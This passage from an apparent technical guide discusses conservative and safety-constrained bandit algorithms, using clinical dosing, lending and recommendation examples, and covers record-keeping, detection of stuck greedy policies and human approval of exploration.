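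The limit slows learning. In the worst case, the extra regret is inversely proportional to the allowance α, so halving α doubles it. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of this kind, even one that only has to meet the requirement at the end. In their simulations, where the baseline succeeded 50% of the time and the best alternative 60%, Conservative UCB with a 10% allowance eventually did nearly as well as unrestricted UCB.

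Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the method to decisions that depend on a context. Their algorithm checks a proposed action against the worst still-plausible set of weights and falls back on the baseline if the total might drop too low. In a simulation with 100 arms and the tenth-best as the baseline, the conservative algorithm met the requirement throughout the first 1,000 decisions, while the unrestricted one broke it in a substantial share of them, especially when the allowance was small. They also proved that the extra regret from caution eventually stops growing, because the algorithm returns to the baseline only a limited number of times.

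### What a guarantee on the total does not protect

A budget limits only the total number of successes the operator loses. The operator can stay within it while giving 50 people a treatment that never works, and all 50 could come from one group. A death counts as one lost success, the same as a headache that didn't go away.

This gets worse as the reserve grows. After 10,000 uses of the baseline in the example, the system has 300 successes in reserve, enough to allow a useless treatment for more than 500 people in a row. An operator who wants a steady standard of care should cap the reserve, which the basic method doesn't do.

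*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) addresses this problem for limits on cost. If the expected cost alternates between slightly above and slightly below the limit, the running total looks fine even though the system breaks the limit half the time. The paper therefore counts only the excesses, so a round below the limit can't cancel one above it. In simulations of a drone and a building's control system, the total excess was six to nine times lower than under methods that allow cancellation. The main guarantee averages over contexts, so the cost can exceed the limit in some contexts if it stays below the limit in others. A second version applies the limit in every context. Both allow some excess while the system learns.

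A stricter rule applies the limit to each decision separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action's expected reward to be at least the set share of the baseline's. In the running example, each person would need at least a 57% chance of success. This rules out an untested treatment unless other results already provide information about it. Similarly, a robot that explores within a safe set can enter only the places that its existing measurements indicate are safe.

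Even then, the limit covers only expected reward. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead sets a floor on the total reward the system has actually received. This suits a company that has to pay its bills, and the paper assumes a baseline with a constant, known reward. The floor doesn't suit a clinic, where the baseline's results vary by chance. With a success rate of 60%, the baseline alone produces five or fewer successes in 10 patients 37% of the time, which is below the floor of 5.7.

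For harm to individuals, the most useful recent proposal is Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, which limits the actual cost of each decision. Their main example is a drug whose side effects become both stronger and less predictable as the dose rises. If s is the strength of the dose's effect relative to a full dose, c the patient's expected toxicity at full dose, κ the size of the random variation and τ the limit, a dose is acceptable when

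s × (c + κ × √(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

The actual toxicity then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose c is 0.5, κ is 0.2 and τ is 0.6. A limit on expected toxicity would allow the full dose, although with normally distributed variation, toxicity would exceed 0.6 in 31% of such patients. With δ at 1%, the formula allows only 54% of the full dose. In this model, the expected benefit falls by the same proportion.

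This rule still permits up to 10 excesses per 1,000 patients. It also depends on knowing how effects scale with dose and on a correct bound for the random variation. That bound is hardest to establish for rare, severe reactions, so the rule can't replace a ban on actions that risk irreversible harm.

### When users compare two options

When a system learns by asking users which of two answers they prefer, falling back on the baseline can stop it from learning. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that if both answers are the baseline, the user has nothing to compare and the choice is random. The paper also proves that using Kazerouni and colleagues' safety test in this setting can produce linear regret, because comparisons reveal only differences in quality, not absolute quality.

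The proposed remedy is to show the baseline beside the answer that would be most informative to compare with it. In simulations, this kept the system within its limit at every step, while unrestricted versions broke the limit early in nearly all settings. However, the limit applies only to the better of the two answers, so the other can be arbitrarily bad. That may be harmless when someone is choosing between two drafts of a letter, but an assistant that answers medical questions needs a minimum standard for both answers, because the user may follow the worse one.

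### Learn from existing records first

Most operators have records from an earlier system, and they can learn from these without further exploration. The danger is trusting a good average from very few cases. Suppose the records show that drug A worked in 60% of 900 patients and drug B in 6 of 9 (67%). A greedy policy would choose B. A pessimistic rule ranks each drug by the bottom of its range of plausible success rates. With the margin used in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) and a 5% error setting, the bottom of the range is about 55% for A and 21% for B, so the rule chooses A.

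Pessimism suits a system that will make few decisions, since it stays close to what the records support. Over a long horizon, though, it can keep choosing the worse drug. The pessimistic rule keeps the highest lower estimate that each arm has ever had, so A's can't fall below 55%, and B's can't rise above 21% without new results. The rule will therefore always choose A and never get new results for B, even if B is the better drug. An optimistic UCB rule, by contrast, would test B at once, even if only one patient remained and nobody could benefit from the answer.

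Sentenac and colleagues combine the optimistic and pessimistic rules using a budget like the one in conservative bandits. The pessimistic choice is the baseline, and the system makes the optimistic choice whenever the budget allows. If the operator knows the horizon, the system can also count gains it expects to make later toward the budget, so a longer horizon leads to more exploration early on. The researchers prove that, for a range of datasets, the combined rule does nearly as well as the better of the two at any horizon. If the records cover every arm equally, the optimistic rule is at least as good as the pessimistic one at every horizon.

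*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the method to arms that share features, so a result from one arm gives information about the others. Both papers assume that the number of records per arm was fixed independently of the results. A greedy policy chooses arms based on earlier results, so its records violate this assumption and the guarantees don't cover them.

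### What greedy records cannot show

A more basic limitation is that records from a greedy policy contain no outcomes for actions the policy never took. The weighting method from the lending example can't fill that gap because there are no results to weight. Kazerouni and colleagues similarly note that baseline data may give good estimates only in a "limited subspace" of the possible actions.

Suppose a new policy agrees with the old one for 80% of patients, and 60% of those patients recover. It gives the other 20% a drug that such patients have never received. Its overall success rate could be anything from 48% to 68%, and a million more records from the old policy would not narrow that range. A model can produce a single estimate, but that estimate depends on assuming that the untested patients resemble the tested ones.

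A greedy policy that has switched from one option to another will have some results for both. But those results come from different periods, and the timing of the switch depended on them. A small, recorded amount of randomisation between options with nearly equal estimates would allow a fairer comparison. Picking the option that looks slightly worse is still exploration, so the usual consent rules apply.

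Some operators get varied data as a side effect of another obligation. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues, 2025) considers a film platform that guarantees each content provider a minimum revenue. Without contexts (here, genres), the guarantee forces the platform to keep showing every provider's films, so it learns about all of them. But if the guarantee covers revenue from all genres combined, the platform can meet it by showing only a provider's comedies and learn nothing about the same provider's action films.

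### What to record

The operator has to decide on the records before launch, because nobody can reconstruct most of them later. Each decision needs:

- the context exactly as the system received it, and the options that were open;
- the estimate for every option, including those the system passed over;
- the option chosen, the probability of choosing it, and whether the choice was exploratory;
- the version of the model, and any change a human made to its decision;
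- the outcome and the date it arrived, with missing outcomes marked as missing.

The last item prevents a common error. If patients who do badly stop attending, a system that ignores missing outcomes will overrate the treatment they received.

### Signs of a stuck policy

A stable average reward and accurate forecasts are weak evidence that a greedy policy has found the best option, because a policy that has settled on a decoy has both. The useful evidence is about the options the policy no longer uses.

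The clearest sign is an arm with few results and no recent ones, especially if the policy dropped it right after a run of failures. An arm dropped after 10 results is worth rechecking, but this is rarely true after 1,000. The smallest eigenvalue gives an earlier warning if it stops growing, because this can show that the policy has stopped using an arm for one kind of person while still using it for others.

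Evidence that the policy is wrong can also come from outside the system. Another hospital may get better results with the abandoned drug, or patients may do better when their doctors override the software. The patients being compared may differ in other ways, so such evidence is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the policy is wrong.

The operator should test the alarm before relying on it. One way is to simulate a case where the best arm is the one the policy is most likely to drop, and count how many people the system serves before the alarm goes off. If that takes 1,400 people and the system will serve 2,000 in total, the alarm comes too late to be much use.

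### When conditions change

Bastani and colleagues assume that the people who arrive always come from the same population. They consider this reasonable for trials of treatments for a non-infectious disease, but an epidemic, a recession or a new product can make the assumption false.

A greedy policy reacts slowly when the arm it uses gets worse. Suppose drug A has worked in 60% of 10,000 patients and drug B's rate is 50%. Resistance then reduces A's true rate to 45%. If the policy averages all its results since launch, A's average won't fall to 50% until another 20,000 patients have received it, which means 1,000 fewer successes than if they had received B. An average of the latest 1,000 results would fall to 50% after about 670 patients, with 33 fewer successes than B.

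Such a window doesn't help if the unused drug gets better. If a new formulation raises B's rate to 70%, the policy produces no results that could reveal the change, so the operator has to learn about it from another source or schedule a new test.

The Greedy-First check has the same weakness, because its data matrices include all past results. In the clinic above, a drug with 2,000 results from each type of patient would score 4,000 and stay above the threshold until patient 160,000, however old those results were. The operator should therefore also calculate the scores from recent decisions alone, although the proof doesn't cover this version.

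Other changes can undo the original justification without affecting any result:

- The operator extends the system from 400 people to 10,000, so a test that wasn't worth its cost now is.
- A new referral rule sends all the older patients elsewhere, and the variety that kept both drugs in use disappears.
- The baseline improves from 0.6 to 0.7, but the budget still uses the old figure. A trial of an arm with a rate of 0.6 then appears to cost nothing, although it loses 0.1.

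The written justification should name the conditions it depends on, and a change in any of them should prompt a new review. The justification should also have an expiry date, since some changes will go unnoticed.

### Who may approve a switch

Greedy-First, as published, switches to exploration automatically. In deployment, that would change what the system does to people without anyone approving the change or asking those people for consent. The software should raise an alarm and stay greedy, or return to standard practice, until an authorised person decides what to do.

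The developers should not make that decision alone, because they benefit from the data and usually don't bear the harm. In a hospital, the ethics board and the doctors responsible for the patients should decide together. At a lender, the risk and compliance staff should decide together and limit any test to applicants near the cut-off. For a news or video feed, a product manager can approve any trial that the outside screener described earlier does not send to full review. A robot in a public place should not have an exploring mode.

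An approval should state the maximum number of trials, which groups may take part, what harm would end the test, and when it must finish. Any doctor or safety officer on duty should be able to halt exploration without waiting for the committee that approved it.

The reviewers also need a deadline, because a stuck policy keeps doing harm while they deliberate. If the abandoned drug's success rate is 0.1 higher and the clinic treats 50 patients a day, each day of delay loses five successes. Reviewers can avoid most of that delay by agreeing before launch on the test they would accept if the alarm went off.
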